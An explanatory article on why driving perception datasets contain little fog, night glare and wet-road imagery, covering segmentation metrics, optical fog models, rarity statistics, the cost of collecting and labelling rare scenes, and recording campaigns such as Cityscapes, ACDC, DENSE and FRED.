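# Why training data for perception models lacks fog, glare and wet roads, and what it costs to collect and label it

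## Perception models, pixel labels and operating conditions

A perception model turns data from cameras and other sensors into a description of the scene around a vehicle, such as where the road runs and where people are standing. Driverless vehicles and the lane-keeping functions in ordinary cars depend on such models. Engineers train a model by collecting images, labelling them with the correct answers, and adjusting the model until its output comes close to the labels. What the model can recognise therefore depends heavily on which images the collection holds. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) points out that the prominent public collections of street scenes, including Cityscapes, Mapillary Vistas and KITTI, consist mostly of daytime images in clear weather. The paper's own dataset, also called ACDC, covers fog, night, rain and snow.

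### How a model learns from labels

Training is a minimisation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, write it down for a model that finds lane markings, and the same form fits other perception tasks:

minimise over θ the average of L(f_θ(I), y) over all pairs (I, y) in D

Here I is an image, y is its label and D is the training set. The model f has adjustable parameters θ, and the loss L grows as the model's output gets further from the label. A training program computes the loss on a small batch of images, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The average covers only the images in D. If three images in a thousand show fog, errors on those three contribute little to the average unless they are very large, so training fits the parameters mainly to the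 other 997.

*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) surveys 78 datasets and describes labels at several levels of detail. An image class labels the whole picture, for example as "fog" or "congestion". It can trigger a warning but doesn't give a location. A bounding box is a rectangle around an object, usually stored as the coordinates of one corner plus a width and a height. It is enough to locate a car or a cyclist, but it fits the road poorly because the road bends, narrows and runs behind other things.

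Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, producing a map the same size as the image. Other software can use this map to find where the drivable surface ends and the pavement begins. The map does not separate individuals, so two pedestrians who overlap in the image form one region. Telling them apart requires a further task, instance segmentation. To train a segmentation model, someone must supply pixel-level labels, which give a reference class for each pixel. Cityscapes has 5,000 images with fine pixel-level labels. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Omran and colleagues defined 30 classes but used only 19 for scoring, because the others were too rare. They also told annotators to mark unclear pixels as "void", and both training and scoring skip those pixels. This rule excludes little useful data in clear weather, but in fog or darkness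 it would remove the parts of the image where a model most needs examples.

### Measuring the overlap: IoU and mIoU

The usual score for segmentation is intersection over union (IoU), which compares the pixels that the model gave to a class with the pixels that truly belong to it:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of pixels the model correctly assigned to the class, FP is the number it wrongly assigned to the class, and FN is the number of pixels in the class that it missed. Suppose an image has 100 true pedestrian pixels and the model marks 80 pixels as pedestrian, 60 of them correctly. Then TP is 60, FP is 20 and FN is 40. The union of the true and predicted regions is 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels, so IoU = 60/120 = 0.5.

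Plain pixel accuracy would hide this failure. If the image has 10,000 pixels, the model's 60 wrong pixels still leave it with 99.4 percent accuracy. A model that found no pedestrian would still score 99 percent, with an IoU of zero.

Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average IoU over all classes, with each class weighted equally. If IoU is 0.95 for road, 0.85 for car and 0.50 for person, mIoU is 0.77, which papers often print as 77 percent.

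The score has a weakness that matters for bad visibility. Pixels are pooled over the whole test set, so large objects dominate, as Cordts and colleagues warn. Take one pedestrian close to the camera who covers 10,000 pixels and another far off who covers 100. A model that outlines the first perfectly and misses the second altogether scores 10,000/10,100, or 0.99. Fog removes distant objects first, so a modest fall in IoU can go with the loss of most distant pedestrians. (Cordts and colleagues added a second score that weights pixels by object size for this reason.)

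### What fog, glare and water do to an image

An operating condition is the state of weather, light and road surface in which a system works. Sakaridis and colleagues define normal conditions as daytime with good visibility and no rain, snowfall or snow on the ground. An adverse condition is any condition that degrades the image, including common ones such as night.

**Fog.** Droplets in the air do two things to the light on its way to the camera. They scatter away part of the light coming from an object, and they scatter daylight from elsewhere into the lens. The standard optical model, which *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) used to add fog to driving scenes, combines the two effects:

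I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

J is the brightness a pixel would have in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and I is the brightness the camera records. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. It decreases as the distance d or the attenuation coefficient β increases, where β measures how thick the fog is.

For β = 0.02 per metre, t is exp(−1) = 0.37 at 50 m and exp(−2) = 0.14 at 100 m. If a dark car has a brightness of 50 and the background at the same distance has a brightness of 100, fog multiplies both values by t and adds the same term, A(1 − t), to each. The difference of 50 therefore shrinks to about 18 at 50 m and 7 at 100 m, and both car and background move closer to the grey of the fog.

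By convention, visibility is the distance at which t has fallen to 0.05, or roughly 3/β. *SynFog* (2024) pairs β = 0.02 with a visibility of 150 m and classes it as dense fog. Meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1 km, which corresponds to β above about 0.003, so the word covers a wide range of images. Using a single β assumes that fog is uniform across the scene, but real fog is patchy. The formula is still good enough that Mohamed and Huang (2026) base their fog simulation on it in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*.

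Beyond some distance, the remaining contrast is too weak to distinguish from the camera's noise, and nobody can tell from the image alone what is there. Such parts of an image are called invalid regions. Darkness and glare also produce them.

**Night glare.** *ISETHDR* (Liu, Shah and Wandell, 2024) reports that headlamps and streetlights can be 100,000 times as bright as the dark areas next to them. Most image sensors cannot capture that range in one exposure. In the dark areas, a typical small pixel collects only a few dozen photons during an exposure of a sixtieth of a second. Photon counts fluctuate by about their square root, so a count of 36 is uncertain by about 6, and a pedestrian whose clothes are a tenth darker than the background disappears in the noise.

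The sensor saturates in very bright light. Each pixel can hold only a limited amount of charge, and once it is full it gives the same maximum value however much more light arrives. The saturated area appears as a white patch, and no later processing of the image can recover the differences in brightness within it.

Lens flare also degrades parts of the image beyond the lamp itself. Dust, scratches and the edge of the aperture scatter light into streaks and halos around the lamp, and reflections between the glass surfaces of the lens add fainter ghost images elsewhere. Modern coatings reflect less than 1 percent of the light, and a ghost needs at least two reflections, so it receives less than a ten-thousandth of the lamp's light. But if the lamp is 100,000 times as bright as the road, a ten-thousandth of its brightness is still ten times that of the road. Flare can also look like an object.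 *Flare7K++* (2023) gives the example of a stereo camera, where software may mistake scattered light for a close obstacle.

A longer exposure shows more in the dark areas of an image but loses detail in the bright ones. Liu and colleagues photographed a night scene with a phone camera at exposures from 5 to 40 milliseconds and simulated a similar scene. The cyclist in the photographs and the motorcyclist in the simulation both became easier to see as the exposure lengthened, but at the longest setting, flare from the headlights behind them covered much of their outlines. In the same simulations, a sensor with a second, far less sensitive detector in each pixel kept contrast in places where the main detector had saturated. Low sun causes the same saturation by day, though flare is less visible against a bright background.

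Dry asphalt is rough and scatters light in all directions, but a layer of water smooths the surface and makes it act like a mirror. Headlamps, streetlights and shop windows then appear twice, once in place and once upside down in the road. *IUPUI Driving Videos and Images in All Weather and Illumination Conditions* (2021) notes that the features software finds in the road area may then have nothing to do with the shape of the road. According to Zhang and colleagues, the worst cases for lane detection include sunlight on a wet surface, which can hide the markings completely, and streetlight reflections, whose white and yellow resemble lane paint.

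Wet roads also make real lane markings harder to see at night. Road paint contains glass beads that send headlamp light back towards the vehicle. Gibbons (2006), in *Pavement Marking Visibility Requirements During Wet Night Conditions*, explains that a film of water over the beads changes how they refract light and scatters much of it, so only a small part returns. Gibbons was writing about human drivers, but a camera behind the windscreen depends on the same returning light. The painted lines therefore dim at the same time as reflections on the wet surface produce brighter false lines. The road stays reflective after the rain stops, so a label that records only "rain" or "no rain" doesn't show whether the road is still wet.

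Adding lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, does not necessarily fill the gap. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists missing ground returns on wet asphalt among lidar's known faults. In *FRED*, a dataset of flooded roads in Australia, Malone, Demmel and Glaser (2026) found that lidar often returned no reliable points across most of a water surface.

### Domain shift and the operational design domain

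Images taken in these conditions differ statistically from the dry daytime streets a model was trained on, with other colours, weaker edges, and lights where the road should be. Such a difference between training images and images in use is called domain shift, and it can occur even in ordinary weather. The Cityscapes images all came from daytime drives without heavy rain or snow. When building the dataset, Cordts and colleagues trained a segmentation network on 500 of the images and tested it on subsets of the rest. Compared with its score on the full test set, the network scored 4.5 percentage points higher when the weather was cold and usually cloudy, and 0.9 points lower when it was warm and sunny. Training specifically for one of the two conditions raised the score in that condition but not on the balanced test set, which points to a domain shift and not just to soft light making images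 easier to segment.

One response is to keep the vehicle out of conditions it cannot handle. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to operate, and regulators increasingly hold makers to it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that count environmental and time-of-day restrictions as part of the ODD (the date is from Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs*, 2026). The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a maker seeking a permit to name the ODD and certify that the vehicle is designed to be incapable of driving itself outside it. A United Nations forum followed in June with the first global rules for automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless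 vehicles* (2026). Under the draft of those rules, makers had to describe the ODD, including weather and lighting, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

So a maker without enough foggy images can exclude fog from the ODD, but it still needs those images because fog can form in the middle of a trip. Under the definitions in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, when a vehicle leaves its ODD, either the user takes over or the vehicle brings itself to a stable stop. A vehicle with nobody at the wheel has to detect the fog and then find a safe place to stop while driving in it. Both tasks call for a perception model trained on foggy images.

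### Three senses of "rare"

In this field, a condition can be called rare in three senses. It may account for a small share of driving time or distance. It may be rare in recordings because the vehicles that collect footage were elsewhere or parked when it occurred. Or it may be rare among labelled images, regardless of how often it was recorded.

Conditions that are common on the road can still be scarce in datasets or their labels. Night scenes make up 40 percent of the images with object boxes in the large American dataset BDD100K, but only 3 percent of those with pixel-level labels, by the count of Sakaridis and colleagues. Heavy rain is familiar to drivers in Germany, but the Cityscapes team deliberately did not record in it. Reflections on the road are common after rain, but of eight earlier lane datasets that Zhang and colleagues checked, five contain none and three cover them only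 in part. In most places, dense fog is scarce in all three senses, and so are edge cases, the unusual combinations at the margin of what a system was built for, such as a cyclist in front of oncoming headlights on a wet road.

The remedy depends on why labeled examples are scarce. If a condition is rare in the world, more driving helps, but slowly. If it is only missing from the recordings, drives are needed at other hours or in other places. If the footage exists but has no labels, more driving doesn't help, and the money has to go into searching and annotating the footage.

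For a picture of a wet road at night to reach a training set, the condition has to occur and a vehicle has to be there to record it. The law then has to allow the owner to keep and use footage that shows faces and number plates. A person or a search program has to pick that frame out of a very large archive, and an annotator has to label its pixels, which can take hours for a single image. Each step can use only the images left by the previous one, so the losses multiply. As a hypothetical example, if a condition fills 2 percent of driving time and its share halves at each of the four later steps, it ends up in about one labelled image in 800.

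## How seldom rare conditions turn up in ordinary driving

Road and weather authorities report how often rain and fog occur, but mostly as hours or days at fixed stations, which is not quite the same as time spent driving in those conditions.

### Official figures for rain and fog

California has good figures for rain because its Department of Transportation, Caltrans, needs them to find stretches of road with unusually many wet-weather crashes. In *Estimating Wet-Pavement Exposure with Precipitation Data*, Wang, Veneziano and colleagues (2008) used hourly records from 1,296 weather stations for 1995 to 2005 to calculate the share of hours with at least 0.01 inch (0.25 mm) of rain. The county averages range from 1 percent in Imperial County, a desert on the Mexican border, to 9 percent in Del Norte, on the Oregon border, where the figure includes snow. Los Angeles averages 3 percent and San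 Francisco 5 percent. Caltrans still uses these figures, but warns in its own *Estimating Wet-Pavement Exposure with Precipitation Data* (2026) that climate change may have made them outdated. The project to replace them runs until May 2027.

The table understates how long roads are wet, since it counts only the hours in which rain falls. It also doesn't show how much people drive in the rain. Karr and Guillory pointed out in *A method to determine the exposure of vehicles to wet pavements* (1972) that California's traffic commonly peaks in August, while almost all the rain comes in a few winter months. Suppose it rains in 10 percent of hours in the winter half of the year and never in the summer half, and 40 percent of driving takes place in the winter half. It then rains 5 percent of the time, but only 4 percent of driving takes place in the rain.

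The number of dense fog days depends on the visibility threshold. The British Met Office, in *What is fog?*, defines "dense fog" as visibility below 100 m. KNMI, the Dutch weather service, uses 200 m, and American weather stations use a quarter of a mile, or about 400 m. The figures below come from the Western Regional Climate Center's *Average Number of Days with Heavy Fog*, which uses the American threshold.

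| Days with heavy fog | January | July | October | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, Arizona | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Los Angeles airport | 4 | 2 | 5 | 37 |
| Fresno, California | 12 | 0 | 1 | 39 |
| Santa Maria, California | 5 | 8 | 12 | 87 |
| Stampede Pass, Washington | 24 | 17 | 20 | 252 |

Fresno and Los Angeles airport have nearly the same number of foggy days a year, but 36 of Fresno's 39 fall between November and February. A vehicle that records there from April to September will meet almost no fog. A day counts as foggy even if the fog lasted ten minutes, so these figures don't convert directly into driving time. If we assume the fog lasted four hours on each foggy day, Fresno would have fog for 1.8 percent of the year and 6.5 percent of January.

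Izett, van de Wiel and colleagues (2019), in *Dutch fog*, analysed hourly observations from 15 Dutch stations between 1955 and 2000, using the looser visibility threshold of 1 km. Roughly 9 percent of the observations were foggy in 1958 and only 4 percent in 1959. Autumn and winter accounted for 75 percent of the fog, and the foggiest station had about twice as much as the least foggy. Built-up surroundings reduce fog. At Rotterdam's airport, when the wind blew from the city, fog caused by the ground cooling overnight formed less than half as often as expected. Vehicles that record mainly in cities therefore probably meet less fog than the national average.

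The number of foggy days can vary even more from year to year. National Weather Service records for Bakersfield, California, list 49 days of dense fog in the winter of 1946–47 and 9 the next winter, so how much fog a team records in a single winter depends heavily on luck.

Crash statistics give a rough idea of how rare low visibility is in American driving. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *How Do Weather Events Affect Roads?*, about 12 percent of American crashes between 2019 and 2023 happened in adverse weather. Low visibility from fog, smoke, dust or blowing snow accounted for 4 percent of those, or about 0.5 percent of all crashes. If low visibility raises the risk of a crash, its share of driving is even smaller. But it accounted for 13 percent of the deaths in weather-related crashes, so it matters more than its share of driving suggests.

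### What one scene costs to collect

The share of driving time translates into money in a few steps. Let c be the cost of running a recording vehicle for an hour, including the driver. If a condition fills a share p of driving time, an average hour of driving contains p hours of it. If each hour in the condition yields r distinct scenes, an average hour yields p·r of them, and

cost per distinct scene = c / (p·r)

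If an hour of driving costs $100 and yields 180 new scenes, or one every 20 seconds, a condition present in 0.5 percent of scenes will appear in 0.9 scenes an hour, at about $111 each. A condition present in 30 percent of scenes, as night might be, will appear in 54 scenes an hour, at about $1.85 each. These inputs are illustrative, not measured, but the ratio between the two costs depends only on how common each condition is, so a condition 60 times as rare costs 60 times as much per scene.

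Collecting 5,000 scenes, the number of finely labelled images in Cityscapes, would take 93 hours of driving for the common condition and about 5,600 hours for the rare one. Collecting the rare scenes would take one vehicle nearly two years of driving eight hours every day and cost about $556,000 before labelling.

If c and r stay the same and p is the share of rainy hours from Wang and colleagues, a scene in the rain costs about $56 in Imperial County and $11 in San Francisco. The place and season of driving can therefore change the price several times over for the same vehicle, and targeted weather drives lower it by raising p. The formula also assumes that r is fixed, but on an empty road in fog, new scenes may come less often than every 20 seconds, which would raise the price.

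### Combinations of conditions

Edge cases usually combine several conditions, and their shares multiply. Suppose fog fills 0.5 percent of driving time, night 30 percent, and a pedestrian is crossing ahead 1 percent of the time. If the three were independent, the share of driving with all of them at once would be

0.005 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.000015

or one hour in about 67,000. At the assumed c and r, each such scene would cost about $37,000.

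Independence is a poor assumption here. The Met Office, in *How fog affects travel*, explains that fog in the colder months forms as land cools overnight under clear skies, and often disperses after sunrise. Fog and night therefore coincide more often than chance would have it, while few people are out walking on a foggy night. The correct product uses conditional shares:

P(fog, night, pedestrian) = P(fog) × P(night, given fog) × P(pedestrian, given fog and night)

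If 60 percent of foggy driving happens at night, and a pedestrian is crossing during only 0.2 percent of that, the combination makes up 0.005 × 0.6 × 0.002 = 0.000006 of all driving. The price per scene rises to about $93,000. The first correction makes the scene more common and the second makes it rarer, so with other values it could cost less than if the conditions were independent. A company needs data on the combination itself to know whether the scene would cost more or less, and it lacks that data.

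### Near-copies and events nobody has seen

A camera that records ten frames a second collects 36,000 frames in an hour of fog. Most are near-copies, with the same fog, the same road and often the same car in front. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size. If every pair among n frames has correlation ρ in some quantity, such as the model's error, the variance of the average over the frames is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent frames. So the n frames carry as much information about that average as

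n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.9, this gives 1,000/900.1, or about 1.1. Recording for longer in the same fog hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ. If the 1,000 frames came from 50 unrelated fogs, with 20 frames from each, they would count as about 55.

The formula is only a rough guide to training, because it describes the precision of an average and assumes the same correlation between every pair of frames. If two frames from the same fog show different pedestrians, both are useful for learning what pedestrians look like, but together they provide only one sample of that fog's thickness and light.

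Sending out more vehicles on the same morning raises the chance of recording fog less than it seems to, because fog often affects several places at around the same time. Izett and colleagues found that when fog occurred at one Dutch station, at least one other station also had fog within a few hours in over 90 percent of cases. Foggy days also come in runs. Astoria, on the Oregon coast, normally has 6 days of dense fog in October, but according to the National Weather Service's *Fog Data at Astoria*, it had 8 in a row in October 1974. Recordings from such a week probably show similar weather.

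Some combinations never appear in a collection at all, and that still gives an upper limit on how common they are. If an event has probability p in each of N independent scenes, the chance of missing it every time is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/N

If an event never appears in N independent scenes, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its true frequency at about 3/N, with 95 percent confidence. For example, if 10,000 scenes contain no pedestrian crossing in fog at night, the true frequency could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. The scenes have to be independent because a thousand frames from one fog bank without a pedestrian amount to about one observation, which is too few to set a useful limit.

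By the same rule, a company needs about 3/p independent scenes to have a 95 percent chance of recording an event at least once. For the foggy night crossing, with p = 0.000015 under independence, that is 200,000 scenes, or about $111,000 at the assumed costs. The average price of $37,000 is therefore too small a budget for a company that needs to be fairly sure of getting one example.

### How training weights a rare condition

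The rare scenes that do reach the training set then compete with all the others. The average loss that training minimises splits by condition into

L = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

where p₁ is now the first condition's share of the training images and L₁ is the average loss on them. Suppose fog makes up 0.5 percent of the images and has a loss of 2.0, while the clear images have a loss of 0.2. Fog contributes 0.010 to the total and clear weather 0.199. Halving the loss in fog lowers the total by 0.005, and so does an improvement of 2.5 percent in clear weather. The average makes no distinction between the two.

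Reweighting multiplies each image's loss by a chosen factor. If fog appears in 0.5% of images, an engineer can give it half the total weight by multiplying the loss on foggy images by 0.5/0.005 = 100 and on clear ones by 0.5/0.995, or about 0.5. Reducing the average foggy loss then counts as much as reducing the average clear loss by the same amount.

The weighting increases variance because half the total weight now falls on very few images. Suppose 50 images in a set of 10,000 are foggy. The effective sample size of a weighted average is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, here 10,000²/502,500, or about 199. The weighted loss is then roughly as noisy as an unweighted loss over 199 images. Training also becomes less steady. If each batch has 32 images, 85 percent of batches contain no fog, and when a foggy image appears, its effect on the parameters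 is a hundred times what it would be without weighting.

Neither enlarging the loss on foggy images nor drawing them more often adds new foggy scenes. Drawing them more often makes the batches vary less than enlarging the loss does, but each of the 50 images then appears about 100 times in every 10,000 drawn, and the model may memorise them without learning much about fog in general.

Liu and Feng (2022) make a more general argument about this noise in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, a later version of which appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2024. By "curse of rarity" they mean that the events of interest are so rare that most of the data contain little information about them. Their argument concerns the gradient, the slope of the objective in each parameter, which sets the direction of every training step. They divide scenes into a common set A and a rare set B, and assume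 that the gradients from A cancel out on average, so that everything still to be learned comes from B. But each scene in A still has its own gradient, and in a finite batch these gradients add noise.

They then compare two estimates of the average gradient, one that uses every scene and one that replaces the gradients from A with zero. Both are right on average. But if the squared gradient is independent of whether a scene is rare, the first has at least 1/ρ_B times the variance of the second, where ρ_B is the share of rare scenes. That factor is 200 for a share of 0.5 percent and a million for a share of one in a million.

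The two assumptions fit different stages of training. Gradients from clear scenes cancel out once a model has learned clear weather, but Liu and Feng expect the squared gradients to be independent of rarity mainly at the start, when random initial values dominate. For a perception model, the factor 1/ρ_B is therefore better read as an illustration than a prediction. Dropping the common scenes removes noise but adds no information, because the estimate still depends on the same few rare scenes.

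Liu and Feng first propose training on the rare set, but they see defining that set as the main difficulty. It can't contain only crashes, because a model also has to learn from near misses. They add that research on unbalanced image collections mostly deals with ratios of about 100 to 1, while the ratio in safety-critical driving may be a million to 1. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.4 million miles of driving at Waymo, the driverless-car company, and kept 0.03 percent of the distance as rare scenarios. That is about 1 mile in 3,300, which falls between the two ratios.

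### Frequency and accuracy in models trained on web images

The broadest evidence on how accuracy depends on the number of examples comes from outside driving. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied models that learn from images and captions collected from the web. One family, CLIP, can classify images into categories it wasn't specifically trained on. The researchers took 4,029 concepts from 27 tests and counted how often each occurred in five training collections. The main count included an image only if both its caption and an image-tagging program indicated the concept. They then compared the counts with the performance of 34 models.

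Performance rose in a straight line as frequency rose exponentially:

accuracy ≈ a + b·log₁₀(f)

f is the number of training images with the concept, and a and b depend on the model and the test. Every tenfold increase in f is associated with the same gain. If that gain were 10 percentage points, going from 1,000 to 10,000 images would require 9,000 more images, and the next 10 points would require another 90,000. At the illustrative $111 a scene, the first step would cost about $1 million and the second about $10 million.

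Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models do better on frequent concepts only because the training collection contains images very like the test images. They removed the 50 million most similar images from a collection of 200 million and retrained a model, and frequency still predicted performance. Frequency also predicted performance for models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions. However, the main result compares different concepts, and rare concepts may also be harder. The concepts were objects, places and actions, so applying the relation to fog or glare on a road is an extrapolation.

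Later work qualifies the finding. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) reports a method that draws rare concepts more often during training. It did better on rare concepts than a standard method that processed twice as many samples, with negligible loss on common ones. Resampling can therefore change, to some extent, how often a model trains on a concept without any new data being collected. Some concepts also departed from the straight line, including frequent ones with low accuracy.

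For edge cases, it matters more whether a model trained on two things separately can recognise them together. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP models on photographs whose objects had each appeared in the training data but never all together. The models matched these photographs with their captions almost as well as they matched photographs of familiar combinations. The geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies predicted success, so one rare object lowers expected performance even if the others are common. If this held for weather, a model would need many examples of fog and many of cyclists, but few of cyclists in fog.

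Wiedemer and colleagues' result may not extend to fog, because they tested only combinations of objects. A second object leaves most of the first one's pixels unchanged, whereas fog changes them all. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) also reports a conflicting result. It used synthetic images of paired concepts and measured how much more often each pair occurred together in the training captions than independence would predict. CLIP's accuracy had a 0.99 correlation with this measure, and the gap in accuracy was 18 percent. The two studies used different tasks and kinds of images, which may explain part of the disagreement. Until someone repeats them with weather, it would be risky to assume that a model can recognize a foggy crossing after learning fog and crossings separately.

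A web-trained model can also lose its knowledge of rare things when it is trained further on ordinary driving data. In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,000 rare driving scenes and tested vision-language models before and after such training. In one example, the driving model RecogDrive overlooked curbs and rocks that the general model it was built on had recognised. Freezing part of the model reduced the forgetting but made it worse at the driving tasks. Models trained on a single driving dataset retained less than models trained on the same amount of data from several sources.

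## Why recording drives miss fog, glare and wet roads

Companies schedule recording drives during working hours, near their bases and under safety rules, which tends to keep fog, low sun and standing water out of the footage. A vehicle driven at random hours in random places would record each condition about as often as it occurs.

### Conditions that end before the crew arrives

Fog is local, and public weather data often misses it. According to Waymo's *What's in the forecast* (2022), weather stations are mostly at airports, and conditions at San Francisco's airport can differ a great deal from those in the city's Sunset district. A station on Mount Umunhum in Santa Clara County doesn't help either, because at 3,553 feet it is above most of the Bay Area's clouds, which lie between 1,500 and 2,500 feet. Satellites and weather radar don't measure conditions near the ground directly, especially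 under cloud.

Waymo got around this by using its own cars as weather stations. Software estimates the visibility around each car from its sensor data, and the fleet's combined estimates form a map of the fog as it moves in from the Pacific and clears in the morning. The cars also detect drizzle that wets the road but doesn't show up on the National Weather Service's radar. But such a map requires a fleet that already drives in the foggy area, so a university group with one car has to rely on the forecast.

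Even a poor forecast can make fog much cheaper to record. Suppose a crew costs $100 an hour and goes out for four hours whenever fog is forecast. If one forecast in three is right, and each correct one leads to two hours of fog, the group pays for 12 hours of work to record those two hours, or $600 per foggy hour. If the crew instead drove as usual and met fog 0.5 percent of the time, each foggy hour would cost $20,000. These figures are only illustrative, but following forecasts would still save money if the forecasts were much worse. The group needs a crew willing to leave before dawn at short notice and a car that is free that day.

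Recording drives can easily miss low sun, even though its timing is predictable to the minute. At 40 degrees north, roughly the latitude of Denver, the sun at the equinox takes about 52 minutes to climb from the horizon to 10 degrees, and as long to sink in the evening. If it dazzles a forward camera only when the road points within 20 degrees of it, and roads run equally in all directions, a car that is out for both periods faces the sun for a ninth of those 104 minutes, or about 12 minutes a day. Cloud and tall buildings reduce that further. A crew working from nine to five by solar time would miss both periods. To record low sun on a wet road, a crew also needs the clouds to break soon after rain.

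### Cautious crews and dirty lenses

A recording drive is one of the first trips to cancel in dangerous weather. Before a storm in November 2026, San Francisco officials asked people to avoid nonessential travel because of possible flooding and high winds, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Crews that do go out stay a safe distance from the hazard. For the flooded-road dataset FRED, Malone and colleagues had a person drive the car as close to the water as was safe. The images therefore mainly show floods as the car approaches them, and probably show little of what a camera sees once the car is in the water.

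Bad weather can also spoil the recording itself. Waymo says it can leave droplets, dirt and ice on the sensors, and Jalopnik's *Chasing Winter Storms Will Be A Frigid Nightmare For Waymo* reports that ice on a lidar lens can cut the data received by 99 percent. If a team discards the affected footage, it loses the bad-weather scenes it set out to record.

The alternative is to shelter the camera. For ACDC, Sakaridis and colleagues mounted a GoPro in front of the windscreen at night and in clear weather, but behind it in fog, rain and snow. This kept the lens dry, but it meant that only the bad-weather images were shot through glass. A model trained on both rainy and clear images might therefore learn to treat reflections in the glass as a sign of rain.

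Waymo's robotaxis have an automatic cleaning system with heating elements, so they don't have to pull over when their lenses get dirty. Their footage is therefore more useful for training Waymo's own models than for training a model that must work through a dirty lens.

### Fleets in mild places

Driverless taxi services began in cities with easy weather. In *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*, Fish counts three of Waymo's earlier cities, Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, as warm-weather cities. Phoenix rarely has fog, while San Francisco is often foggy but rarely gets snow. In *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), Waymo reports tens of thousands of miles driven in snow and more than 100 million fully autonomous miles, a ratio of less than one to a thousand.

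Most snow data comes from special trips. Waymo's cars went to Lake Tahoe in 2012 and again in 2017, when Waymo announced it was collecting snow data to train its software (Fortune, 2017). The company later sent cars to Upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada.

Moving cars to a colder city doesn't guarantee winter weather. Waymo came to Denver in September 2025 expecting to test in snow and ice, but the city then had its warmest winter in decades, according to Westword's *Will Denver’s Snowless Winter Affect Waymo’s Rollout?*. People drove a dozen cars around the city for five months to map it and encountered hardly any winter weather. Waymo replied that its cars had meanwhile driven through lake-effect snow in the Midwest and freezing rain in the Northeast, and that lessons from one car benefit the whole fleet. That is a fair answer for a company with cars in many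 cities, but a team with cars only in Denver would have had to wait another year.

### Cityscapes and the choice of good weather

Some datasets exclude bad weather by design. The Cityscapes team recorded in 50 cities in spring, summer and autumn, only by day, and in weather described on the Cityscapes website as good or medium. Without winter or night recordings, the dataset misses snow, a large part of the fog season, and streetlights reflected in wet roads.

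Cityscapes left out adverse conditions because, as Sakaridis and colleagues recall, Cordts and colleagues argued that these need specialised methods and datasets of their own. The team instead sought variety in streets, backgrounds and moving objects. Annotators labelled the twentieth frame of each 30-frame, 1.8-second snippet, so the 5,000 finely labelled images come from 2.5 hours of recording. A dataset of that size could have covered many foggy mornings. Many later models were trained on Cityscapes, so the team's choice of weather had a wide effect. Other researchers have since published versions of its images with simulated fog and rain.

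### Campaigns that went looking for bad weather

DENSE, a European research project, aimed to make sensors work in severe weather. Its vehicle carried ordinary cameras, lidar, radar, a far-infrared camera and a gated camera, which sends out pulses of near-infrared light and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance returns. This removes much of the glow that nearby fog would add to the image. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019) lists heavy fog, heavy snow and severe rain among the rare scenarios the team met in more than 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe.

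The drives collected 12,000 samples on the road, or about 1.2 per kilometre, according to the DENSE website. At an average of 60 km/h, one vehicle would need about 170 hours to cover the distance, or three weeks of eight-hour days. Not all of the samples show bad weather, and the labels are only bounding boxes.

ACDC has the pixel-level labels that DENSE lacks. Sakaridis and colleagues recorded several days of video in Switzerland, mostly in towns, and allowed only one adverse condition per recording. The foggy drives, for example, took place by day and without rain or snow. The researchers kept only the stretches where the condition was intense. For each recording, they also drove the same route in clear weather and matched the frames of the two drives by GPS position.

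From this footage the team chose about 1,000 images for each of fog, night, rain and snow. Any two images from one recording had to be at least 20 seconds or 50 m apart, whichever came first. Above 9 km/h, a car covers 50 m in less than 20 seconds, so collecting 1,000 foggy images requires at least about 50 km of driving in intense fog. Limiting each recording to one condition makes it easier to compare fog with rain, but it excludes fog at night and rain at night, which are closer to the edge cases that cause trouble.

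FRED shows how little footage a recording campaign may capture of a rare event. Malone and colleagues recorded most of it around Brisbane after major floods in early 2025, at five sites ranging from large puddles to a stream running across the road. The published set has about 5,340 samples. At roughly ten samples a second, that is about nine minutes of driving, including the dry runs the team later made at four of the sites. The dataset still fills a gap. Puddle-1000, an older public set, went offline when its storage service closed, and downloading another, Night-Puddle, appears to require a Chinese phone number.

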